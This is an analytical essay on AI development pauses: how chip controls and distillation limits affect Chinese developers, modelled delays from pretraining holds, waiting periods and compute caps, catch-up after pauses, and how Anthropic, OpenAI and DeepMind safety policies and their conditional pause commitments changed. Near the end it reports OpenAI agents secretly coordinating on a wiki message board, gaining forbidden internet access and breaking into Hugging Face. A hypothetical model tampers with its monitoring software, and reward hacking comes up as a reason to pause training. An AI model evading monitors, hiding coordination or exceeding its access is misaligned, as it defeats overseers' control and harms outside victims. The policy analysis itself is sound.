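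Distillation may still have mattered despite Moonshot's success. The company might have improved faster with easier access, and any developer could still train on answers it had collected earlier. There is also some evidence that other Chinese developers have slowed. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Z.AI had missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with roughly three trillion parameters. One person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reported that DeepSeek's next flagship model had also stalled.

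The evidence is thin, and both sides have an interest in how people read it, since American companies want protection for their models and Chinese companies want credit for theirs. The evidence fits a follower that gets some of its progress from the leader but can keep going without it, which is somewhere in the middle rows of the table above. It also complicates the argument that a pause slows followers, because the better a leader blocks distillation, the less its followers depend on it and the less they lose when it pauses.

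Access to chips may matter more. Since 19 November, a US Commerce Department rule has required licences for Chinese companies to access large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Until then, they could use Nvidia's processors without importing them. Moonshot usually takes six months between major releases, but people familiar with its plans told The Business Times that this could become a year or more if it lost that access entirely. Moonshot is particularly exposed because it rents its computing power and prefers overseas providers, according to *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026).

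This could leave Moonshot much further behind. Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, and at the usual interval Kimi K4 would follow in about January 2027. Faisal reports that it may now slip to mid-2027. If K4 is the model that matches Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, the American lead is about two months on the old schedule and seven or eight months on the new one. Raschka's figure of 93 days is compatible with either.

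A longer wait between releases need not slow progress proportionally, since each release may be a larger step. The rule also requires licences rather than banning access, so Moonshot's worst case may not happen. And Chinese developers have reason to find ways to do more with fewer chips. Z.AI released GLM-5.4 in the same week as the report on its delays, and says a new design lets the 750-billion-parameter model match models about three or four times its size. Still, The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* took a bleak view of Chinese developers' prospects. If the controls hold, American companies should have a longer lead over China than the autumn's scores implied.

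The chip rule would not give American companies more time over each other. If either OpenAI or Anthropic paused, the rule would not slow the other. A wider lead over China mainly helps a group of American companies that slow down together, or one that is well ahead of the rest.

### When a pause helps the competition

When one customer gives up chips, data centres can usually find another quickly, as the chip rule has also shown. The Business Times reported that data centres in Asia were approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand. The price of renting one of Nvidia's B300 chips fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, though the rule may not have caused the fall.

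If a developer paused and cancelled its rented computing power, its rivals could rent the chips and train faster. They would then catch up sooner than the developer's lead suggests. The developer can avoid this by keeping the chips and using them to serve customers or to study the fault. It would have to keep paying for them, but a large safety project may need them anyway.

Customers are harder to keep. A company that stops training can still sell its existing models, so it wouldn't lose everyone at once, but its rivals' newer models would gradually become better value. Switching is easy for many business users. Willison tried Kimi K3.1 Pro with a general-purpose command that works with any service that follows OpenAI's format, and found that it was half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. Losing customers would reduce the company's revenue and possibly its training data, since Interconnects suggests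 that closed companies could use feedback from their users to improve their models directly. A pause of a few weeks is unlikely to reduce either much, but one that lasted through several rival releases could leave the company with less money to finish fixing the misalignment.

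## What different pauses stop, and how much delay they buy

Pausing pretraining for six weeks would set a developer back much less than pausing all research for six weeks, because far more work continues when only pretraining stops. Withholding a release interrupts the least work, and stopping all research into more capable models interrupts the most.

### Withholding a release

Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic wanted its safety and security measures to keep up with the pace of development. But staff can still use a withheld model to build the next one. The pause may speed up that work a little, because the chips that would have served the new model to customers are free for research.

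Withholding a release limits misuse and leaves trailing developers with less to distil. But as Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, a company can endanger people without deploying anything, because thieves may steal its algorithms and build a dangerous model themselves. Westover also worries that a company that plans to stop only when a model is too dangerous to deploy will have little margin if stopping takes longer than it expects.

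### Stopping one stage of training

Pausing reinforcement learning holds the affected models at roughly their present level. This makes particular sense when the fault is reward hacking, since more training could strengthen it. During the pause, researchers can still design new tasks and graders, run small experiments and pretrain the next model. Training will then resume with better tasks and graders, so a two-week pause like OpenAI's probably delays progress by less than two weeks.

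A delay to pretraining postpones the next generation of models, but the company can keep improving the current one, so outsiders can't easily tell a sacrifice from a normal gap in the schedule. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining some models and would now use the time and chips for the later stages of training. Another replied that someone would blow the whistle if so. Rojas reported that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models) to work such as alignment, which is some evidence that the delay involved more than scheduling.

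Even a real delay to pretraining lets most research continue. The blogger felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, estimates that final training runs use only about 10% of the computing power that companies devote to research and development. Much of the rest goes to experiments, and companies can apply what they learn from those to the delayed run.

### How the AI Futures Project models delay

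The most detailed public estimates of what these measures achieve come from a simulation, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). It represents AI development as a loop:

1. Human researchers, AI agents and chips for experiments together produce research.
2. The research makes software more efficient, so the same chips can train a better model. Each further improvement is harder to find.
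3. Software efficiency and the computing power used for training combine into a single quantity, "effective compute", which determines how capable the models are.
4. More capable models do more of the research, and the loop runs faster.

To get dates from this, the modellers have to decide how much effective compute a given ability requires. They begin with Automated Coder, the point at which a leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. The original version relied on METR's time horizons, but Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to this milestone, or whether any does.

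They now prefer "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. They estimate how long uplift minus one takes to double and project that trend forward. For example, if AI makes engineers twice as fast today, uplift minus one is 1. After three doublings it would be 8, and engineers would work nine times as fast as they would without AI.

Two later milestones matter for the delay estimates. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is as good at AI research as the best humans and fully automates it. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and could automate nearly all white-collar work. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast that SAR would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately and substantially slowed development (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026).

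The first three rows of this table come from Lifland's reaction to Amodei's November essay, and the last comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026).

| Measure | Who complies | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Anthropic | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period throughout takeoff | Anthropic | About 2 weeks to SAR, 4 weeks to TED-AI |
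| 60–90 day waiting period from January 2027 | American frontier companies, under the law Amodei proposes | About 2 months to SAR, 3.5–5 months to TED-AI |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research from January 2027 | AI companies generally | About a year to the intelligence explosion |

"Takeoff" is the period in which AI increasingly drives its own improvement, and an "intelligence explosion" is the very rapid progress that might result. Lifland's figures are medians from wide distributions, and he stresses that the estimates for the 60–90 day period are highly uncertain. The year in the last row is Larsen and Dean's rough estimate.

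The first two rows describe measures that only Anthropic has announced, so they estimate how far Anthropic would set back its own progress. The example trajectory that Lifland links to for the longer waiting period includes a "Leading lab" in the United States and a Chinese competitor. OpenAI, which is about level with Anthropic, could still reach both milestones on its original schedule. The measures in the last two rows avoid this problem among the companies that comply, but a developer outside the rules could still reach the milestones first.

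### Waiting before internal use

A 14-day wait sets progress back more than a six-week delay to pretraining because the wait applies again to each new model and slows the loop in which AI helps to build better AI. The pretraining delay happens once, and Lifland assumes that research continues throughout. In his model, it sets progress back by only about 5–7% of the six weeks, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate.

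During the wait, the company can keep training and experimenting, but its researchers have to work with an older model. At first this hardly matters, because a two-week-old model is nearly as good as the newest one. It slows research more as models improve faster and do more of the research themselves. This would explain why TED-AI is delayed about twice as long as SAR.

elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, call this kind of rule a lag and contrast it with a freeze. Under a lag, researchers get every new model eventually. Under a freeze, they may never use a model above a fixed level of capability for AI research, however old it is. A freeze therefore interferes more and more as the company's best models move further above the limit.

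Lifland's estimates for the longer waiting period assume that it applies to every incremental improvement, which he acknowledges is generous. Amodei proposed it only for models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company that improved its models in small steps might rarely have to wait. The 14-day estimate also assumes that Anthropic keeps the rule throughout takeoff, but the company has adopted it as an experiment.

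Estimates of how much AI speeds up research today also differ. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below half, because a company whose researchers become more productive also has good reason to give them more chips. If Tadepalli is right, denying researchers the newest model would probably slow them less than METR's figure implies, and denying them chips would slow them more.

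### Cutting the computing power for capabilities research

Under a cap on computing power, researchers can still use any model, but they can run fewer experiments and fewer AI agents. Larsen and Dean propose limiting capabilities research to 15% of a company's computing power. In their example, before the cap, a company uses 64% for capabilities research, 19% for serving customers and 4% for other research. They count any work that makes models more capable as capabilities research, even if it also makes them safer, and they admit that the boundary is hard to define.

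A formula that Tadepalli takes from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt gives a feel for the effect:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

If a company cuts researchers' share of its computing power from 64% to 15%, they keep about 23% of what they had. If the amount of labour stayed the same, software would improve at about 52% of its former pace. But AI agents run on the same chips, so the cut could reduce labour too. If agents did all the work and the company cut their numbers in the same proportion, the pace would fall to 23%. For a company that still relies partly on human researchers, the pace would be between these two figures. Smaller training runs would slow software progress further.

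*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a different model, in which AI's time horizon grows in proportion to the growth of computing power. If the time horizon had been doubling every six months, halving the growth rate of computing power would lengthen that to twelve months. Unlike a six-week delay, this delay would keep growing for as long as the restriction lasted. But the model assumes that software alone won't drive an intelligence explosion, the event Larsen and Dean are trying to delay.

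elifland and romeo think a cap slows progress immediately while a lag has more effect in the long term, so they would ideally combine them. They consider the two close enough in value to support whichever is more feasible. Larsen and Dean are "not very confident in any given detail" of their proposal. They also expect that a year's delay would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to use the year to prepare something more durable.

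Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modelled a company that divides its computing power between capabilities research, safety research and customers. Giving safety research more chips delayed new capabilities if the chips came from capabilities research, but not if they came from customers. In a scenario where development at full speed had a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, moving chips from customers to safety research early reduced that chance to 51%. The best allocation rule Gan tested, which also cut capabilities research, reduced it by less than one additional percentage point.

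That result is a serious objection to judging a pause only by the delay it produces. But it depends on the assumption that more computing power for safety research reliably leads to useful knowledge. This seems reasonable when a fix needs many experiments, but less so when it needs a new idea.

### Stopping capabilities research altogether

The simplest full pause the AI Futures Project proposes would require companies to use all their computing power to serve customers. They could keep selling existing models but couldn't train or test anything new at the frontier. This comes closest to stopping a developer's progress completely.

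Some progress would continue even then. A company could generate training data and store it for later, and find ways to run existing models more cheaply. A rule that permitted safety research would allow more progress, since safety and capability work overlap. A developer that wanted a full stop while it repaired a model would face this problem, because it would need chips for the repair.

The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if all American companies stopped. It puts China's current lag at four to eight months, but expects catching up to take longer because Chinese companies would have less to copy. If only one American company stopped just as completely, its American rivals would catch up much sooner because they are closer behind.

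### Six weeks or three days

Amodei called a six-week delay to pretraining "very substantial", but in Lifland's model it delays dangerous capabilities by two or three days. Amodei was writing about a company's position in a close race. Six weeks is about a third of the 4.3-month lead in the earlier example, so the delay could easily cause Anthropic's next model to come out after a rival's instead of before it. Lifland is estimating when dangerous capabilities will arrive, perhaps several models later, when the company may have made up most of the lost time.

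Both can therefore be right about the same delay. But if Lifland's estimate is roughly correct, most of the damage to Anthropic's position should be temporary. The company might lose some sales and trail a competitor for a while, but it would be only days behind its original schedule by the time the most dangerous models arrived. A pause this mild gives the world very little extra time, and companies have less reason to fear it than Amodei's description suggests.

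The six weeks may still help Anthropic's security and alignment work more than a delay of two or three days would. Nobody can steal the weights of a model that doesn't exist yet, so if Anthropic starts training in January, its security staff will have had the full six weeks to prepare, even if later models arrive almost on time.

### Catching up after a pause

A company that resumes work may progress faster than it did before the pause. It can use ideas its researchers had during the pause, any new chips, and what it has learned from rivals' products and publications. felipecalerof calls this stored potential an "overhang" and expects progress to "snap back" when the pause ends. A month-long pause can therefore delay a company by much less than a month.

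The timing of the pause makes a large difference. Suppose a company gains 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index and stops for three months. It then gains 21 points a year for six months, which puts it back on its original path, and after that returns to 14 points a year.

| Distance to the danger threshold when the pause begins | Arrival without a pause | Arrival with the pause | Delay |
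|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | Month 4.3 | Month 5.9 | 1.6 months |
| 10 points | Month 8.6 | Month 8.7 | About 4 days |
| 14 points | Month 12 | Month 12 | None |

The rates are only illustrative, but they show how a three-month pause could produce only a few days' delay. A developer that pauses early may catch up completely before it reaches the danger threshold. If it pauses later, it keeps more of the delay but runs a greater risk of misjudging where the threshold is and stopping too late.

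Catching up can also use up time that safety researchers need. felipecalerof argues that they do their most valuable work in a "critical window" shortly before models become dangerous, when they can study systems that closely resemble the dangerous ones. If the window in this example ran from five to ten points above the starting level, the company would normally take 4.3 months to cross it, but only 2.9 months at the faster pace after a pause. felipecalerof therefore prefers a long slowdown that lasts through the window to a short pause before it.

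AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* is more sceptical that a developer could catch up fully. Progress helps produce more progress, so a company that stops growing its training runs also loses the advances those runs would have made possible. For example, it has no better model to help with its research and no new product to bring in money for chips. In that case, after restarting, the company in the table might gain only 16 or 17 points a year, and more of the delay would remain.

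How far a company can catch up after a pause probably depends on what it stopped. If it only delayed pretraining, its researchers will have a backlog of tested ideas for the next run. If it stopped all capabilities research, they will have far fewer, and the company will have to rely on new chips and what its rivals have discovered. So a deeper pause sets a developer back more while it lasts and is harder to recover from.

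Computing power also affects how quickly a developer can catch up after a pause. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of a leading Chinese rival, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. At that rate, the American company could make up three months of lost ground on the Chinese one in a little over three months. It would have no such advantage over another American company with a similar number of chips.

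Parrack also questions whether an uninterrupted sprint is the right comparison. Forced pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months by the end of October. If a steadier pace had prevented those setbacks, OpenAI might have lost no time overall. This is speculative, since nobody can observe how OpenAI would have fared at a slower pace, but a planned pause that prevents a longer emergency pause could save a developer time.

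## Promises to pause, and the conditions attached to them

Years before the pauses of 2026, developers were promising to stop under certain conditions. Under most of these promises, a developer whose model reaches a stated level of capability will stop training or deploying it until the safeguards required for that level are in place. Anthropic (2026) called these "if-then" commitments when it announced the third version of its safety policy. They are appealing because a company can set the conditions before it has a valuable model and impatient customers.

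Some conditions concern the developer's own model, such as what it can do and how well the company can control it. Others concern competitors, such as how close they are and how careful they seem. The type of condition affects how long a pause lasts. A company that promises to stop until its model is safe must pause for the whole repair, R in the earlier formula. If the promise lapses when a rival catches up, the company has to pause only for the length of its lead, L, or not at all if it has no lead.

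### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI made an early and unusual promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements but said that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

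The Charter's promise binds developers that are behind the leader. Under the later promises, the developer with the dangerous model stops, but the rivals behind it can continue. If every follower made and kept the Charter's promise, a careful leader could take as long as it needed to fix its model.

The weakness of such a promise is that the follower decides whether the leader is close enough to success and careful enough to deserve help. A company that doesn't want to stop can usually find fault with its competitor's safety record. The promise is also easier to apply when it is clear who is ahead. With OpenAI and Anthropic level at the top of the capabilities index in November 2026, it would be hard to say which should step aside.

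### Anthropic's promise and its escape clause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It sorted safeguards into "AI Safety Levels" and matched them to what models could do. For example, a model that could help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons would need the third level, ASL-3, which includes filters on dangerous conversations and stronger protection against theft. Anthropic would pause if it couldn't put the next safeguards in place before its models needed them. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public promise not to train or release models that could cause a catastrophe unless the company had measures that kept the risk acceptable.

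Anthropic's promise to pause always had an exception for competitors, and Williams and Freund trace how that exception grew. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only if AI would help with the defence. Under the second version, from October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it would then also invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

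This was a big change, though it was made in a footnote. An ordinary competitor could hardly release Anthropic from its promise under the 2023 wording, but could under the 2024 wording if it was close behind and less careful. So the promise to pause already depended heavily on rivals sixteen months before Anthropic dropped it.

The old policy did have some effect. Anthropic says it built increasingly accurate filters to meet the ASL-3 standard, which it activated in May 2025. That same month, it narrowed the standard's security requirements to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of users getting past the filters, and that few employees could steal a model. That reasoning may well be right, but the change shows that a company can revise a standard just before it has to meet it.

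### What version 3.0 removed

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a complete rewrite. According to Williams and Freund, Holden Karnofsky, who led the work, said the biggest change was the move away from implied unilateral commitments to pause. The new version also has no series of increasingly strict safety levels. It recommends that the whole industry protect models from theft by the most capable governments, but Anthropic no longer promises to do so alone.

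Another deletion matters more for misalignment. Under the old policy, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make an "affirmative case" that it had identified the main risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and reduced them to an acceptable level. According to its history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026), the company determined on 10 February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but added that confidently ruling it out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. The new policy, which came two weeks later, removed both the threshold and the obligation.

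Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaces the company's earlier promises with a plan it intends to follow whatever its competitors do and a set of recommendations for all frontier developers. For misaligned models in high-stakes settings, it recommends that every developer make a strong argument that its AI won't carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. Anthropic expects to meet this recommendation itself but doesn't guarantee it. Its only unconditional promise about misalignment is to describe its models' capabilities, their behaviour and its monitoring in regular Risk Reports.

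Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed, and that its safeguards would probably prevent the milder faults it knows about from causing a catastrophe. A second new document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists safety goals with target dates. The goals aren't binding, but Anthropic publicly grades itself on them.

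Anthropic's main reason for dropping the promise was the collective action problem. It argued that if careful developers paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen", so it was dropping the promise because it expected to be unable to keep it, before any competitor had forced it to choose.

Anthropic's announcement gave further reasons. Tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer show they were safe, but the results didn't prove they were dangerous either. By the time longer studies finished, stronger models were available. Governments had been slow to act. The security research organisation RAND had also described the highest level of protection against theft as "currently not possible" and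 likely to require help from the national security community, so a promise to stop until that protection existed might have meant stopping indefinitely.

### What Anthropic still promises about competitors

An appendix to the new policy, Appendix A, contains what remains of the promise to delay. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July and leaves these commitments unchanged:

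| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or will very soon, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and deployment until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To delay as needed until its own safeguards reduce risk at least as much as theirs |
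| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The first promise closely matches the earlier formula. Anthropic would pause until it finished the repair or lost its lead, whichever came first, which is exactly the period when a lone pause delays the frontier. The promise doesn't cover the danger from Anthropic's own model after the pause ends.

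The table doesn't cover a situation much like that of late 2026, in which several companies are nearly level and at least one can't show that its models are safe. The first promise doesn't apply because a competitor is close, the second doesn't apply because one of the competitors is careless, and the third never requires a delay. Anthropic could still choose to stop, and its policy has stated this more clearly since April. The company says it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer even where the appendix doesn't require it.

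Much also depends on what counts as "highly capable". A model qualifies if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, which the company has revised twice since February. The threshold is now met if Anthropic's models can replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company observes, or expects, AI progress at double its normal rate, plausibly because AI is automating the research. On the scale used earlier, that doubling would be like going from 14 points a year to 28. AI that only kept progress from slowing down would not meet the threshold.

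Anthropic has already come close to the threshold for the second route. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes how Anthropic's August report put the speed-up at less than a factor of two, while METR, which reviewed the unredacted version, calculated 1.97 from the report's figures. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

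On 10 November, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its planned share sale that it had determined the threshold was met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, but they leave it unclear whether Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, will have one very soon, or neither.

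Whether Anthropic has met the threshold probably makes little difference to whether it must pause. OpenAI's best public model is about level with Anthropic's, so Anthropic can hardly have clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. Meeting the threshold mainly commits Anthropic to safety work, such as ambitious security research, keeping detailed records of its AI development, and searching them for suspicious behaviour by people or AI. It must also obtain an outside review if it publishes a heavily redacted Risk Report on a highly capable model, but none of these commitments requires it to slow down.

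### The rules at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Within months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar ones. The April 2025 revision of OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, required adequate safeguards before OpenAI deployed a model at the "High" danger level. At the next and highest level, "Critical", it called for OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. On paper, this rule is stronger than anything in Anthropic's current policy, because it applies whether or not OpenAI is ahead.

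The same revision introduced a clause under which OpenAI might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said that it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause still drew criticism. It is narrower than Anthropic's 2024 clause in one useful respect, since it applies only after a rival has released a system, and not when one is merely rumoured to be about to catch up.

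OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is weaker on misalignment because its levels measure what a model can do, not what it tends to do. According to the critical analysis *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, only the cybersecurity category triggered safeguards against misalignment, and OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to a model at Critical, which it had to do in 2026. In August of that year, the company announced that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from December 2023 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra as the first model to reach Critical, because of its hacking ability, and set out stronger safeguards for its release.

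OpenAI's newer rules address misalignment more directly. The company now monitors reinforcement learning on its most capable models for concerning activity, which adds about 20% to the computing power needed. It was not running this monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face, because it had underestimated what the model could do. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company also required a review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before release. It hopes eventually to support each frontier training run with a full safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable. In September, OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star", so the lack of a safety case would not yet stop a run.

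Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "Critical Capability Levels" in areas such as hacking and AI research. In the first version, from May 2024, the company said that if its safeguards weren't ready in time, it would put development or deployment on hold, or take other precautions such as more precise testing. In February 2025, it added that some safeguards do society much less good unless everyone adopts them, and that it might not follow its own protocols unless other developers adopted similar ones. Anthropic took roughly the same position a year later in version 3.0 of its own policy. DeepMind's change caused far less controversy, perhaps because few people had understood its original framework as a firm promise to pause.

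The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework requires a safety case before the company releases a model that has reached a critical level. It extends this review to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. That closes part of the gap described earlier, in which a company withholds a model from customers but uses it to build the next one.

### A failed test with a rival two months behind

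Suppose a developer finishes the most capable model in the world, and in testing the model repeatedly tampers with the software that monitors it. The developer expects fixing this to take six months. Its nearest rival is two months behind and has weaker safeguards. Suppose also that the model has passed the capability threshold in the developer's policy. Below that threshold, most of these policies would require little or nothing, however badly the model behaved.

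| Policy | What the developer must do | How the rival could change this |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Pause until it has the required safeguards, here six months | Only in an extreme emergency |
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | The same | Anthropic may lower its safeguards once the rival is about to pass the threshold |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Delay for up to two months, or not at all | The duty ends with the lead, and never begins if the rival will catch up "soon" |
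| OpenAI, April 2025 | At Critical, halt development until safeguards are adequate; at High, hold back deployment | OpenAI may adjust its requirements after the rival releases a high-risk system |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Withhold release until it has an adequate safety case | The company's adherence may depend on what other developers do |

Anthropic's current duty to delay depends on whether two months counts as "soon". If it does, the company may proceed. Otherwise it must stop, but may resume in the third month even if it hasn't fixed the fault. Either way, if staff are using the model and Anthropic determines that it poses significantly greater misalignment risks than earlier models, the company must publish an analysis within 30 days. If the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the danger from competitors, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve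 the Risk Report.

By the earlier formula, a six-month pause delays the frontier by two months, the same as a two-month pause. The extra four months affect only the danger from the developer's own model. If that model had an 8% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, as in the earlier example of one unusually dangerous company, carrying on for those four months would add a risk of about 2.7%. At 2% a year, the risk would be about 0.7%. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause for the extra months too, but it no longer makes that promise.

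The Charter's rule would place no new duty on the leading developer, whose model is faulty. Its rival would have to stop competing and help if it thought the leader was careful and close enough to success. A leader whose model tampers with its monitors might have trouble persuading anyone that it is careful.

### Whether the old promise was worth keeping

Anthropic's defenders argue that a promise kept only by careful companies doesn't make the world safer. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, an essay critical of the company's rewritten commitments, quotes Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, telling Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The essay accepts his reasoning but objects that Anthropic replaced the one rule that could have prevented a release with documents that describe the risk of going ahead.

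Once the pausing developer has lost its lead, Kaplan is right that the frontier keeps advancing, provided that rivals ignore the pause. Critics doubt that they would. Williams and Freund think a real pause would have credibly signaled that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and might have prompted others to tackle the collective action problem. They don't expect the same effect from a Risk Report in which Anthropic admits to unacceptable risk and then justifies deployment anyway. On this view, the promise to pause was most valuable when rivals were racing, because stopping would then have been a big enough sacrifice for people to notice.

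Anthropic had similarly expected that when a model crossed one of its thresholds, it could use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. It now says that this mostly didn't happen, because the evidence was too ambiguous. But Anthropic was only announcing uncertain test results and adding safeguards, so its experience is a poor guide to how others would have responded if it had stopped work at great expense.

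The defenders have a better argument about honesty. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have meant very costly safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare it. November's filing gives this argument some support, since the company declared its most important threshold met based on forecasts, without waiting for proof. But candor was easier because the declaration required so little. Zinner also found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, which is odd for a warning that Anthropic wants other people to act on.

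Critics also object that people had relied on the promise. Williams and Freund say that many understood it as binding, despite the escape clause, and that Anthropic failed to correct them. Some of those people may work at Anthropic. Amodei wrote that many recruits chose the company for its responsible practices, and one of the best known was its public commitment not to build dangerous models without safeguards. Employees who joined for that reason could reasonably feel misled even if they agreed that the old policy had become unworkable.

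The loss of trust also makes a conditional pause of the kind Irving proposed less likely to work, because rivals must believe that Anthropic will stop and resume when it says it will. Anthropic's board can change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company need not publish the new version until the day it takes effect. It has issued five versions in 2026. Most of the later changes were minor or added oversight, but a competitor deciding whether to match a pause would have little reason to treat the current text as fixed.

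Williams and Freund also worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. OpenAI has since mostly strengthened its commitments, adding compulsory monitoring and more reviews, though probably more because of the attack on Hugging Face than because of anything Anthropic did. After some hesitation, Williams and Freund came to see the rewrite more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest account of its limits to a promise it wouldn't keep. They still thought Anthropic could have promised more, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals, and that it should have been pushing harder for regulation if it really believed the problem was collective.

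By November Anthropic was doing so, and it was also delaying its next model. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that Amodei might extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". This condition concerns Anthropic's own work and makes no exception for a rival that catches up, which makes it more like the promise of 2023 than Appendix A in that respect. But Anthropic is not obliged to keep to the condition, and it alone will decide whether it is satisfied.

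## Whether a warning slows everyone or only the developer that saw it

None of these policies requires a company to slow down when a rival finds a fault in the rival's own model, though the company might choose to. If one developer's warning reliably stopped the others, its lead would hardly matter, because they would all pause until the fault was fixed. If not, only the developer that looked hard enough to find the fault loses time fixing it.

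### Private, disclosed and public warnings

A warning may be private, such as an odd test result that only a few employees see. If the developer discloses it, rivals learn as much as the developer chooses to publish. In a public incident, victims outside the company can describe what happened to them without the developer's agreement.

OpenAI largely missed a private warning before its agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using an improvised message board and getting forbidden internet access. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't grasp the significance of this, and staff rebuilt the affected system and resumed testing. The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, and Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI worked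 out on 20 July that its own agents were responsible and said so publicly the next day. The warning had barely slowed even OpenAI in the eight weeks since the team first noticed the agent's behaviour.

Even an incident with outside victims can stay private for a while. OpenAI kept quiet for weeks about its agents' use of a German wiki to coordinate with each other, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*. Reuters made the incident public in early September, according to MacDonald (2026) in *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. OpenAI then conceded that it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing such incidents, as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. On 16 September it published a voluntary scheme, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of unexpected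 or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Rivals may therefore have learned of some of these faults months late, a long delay when the leader is only a few months ahead.

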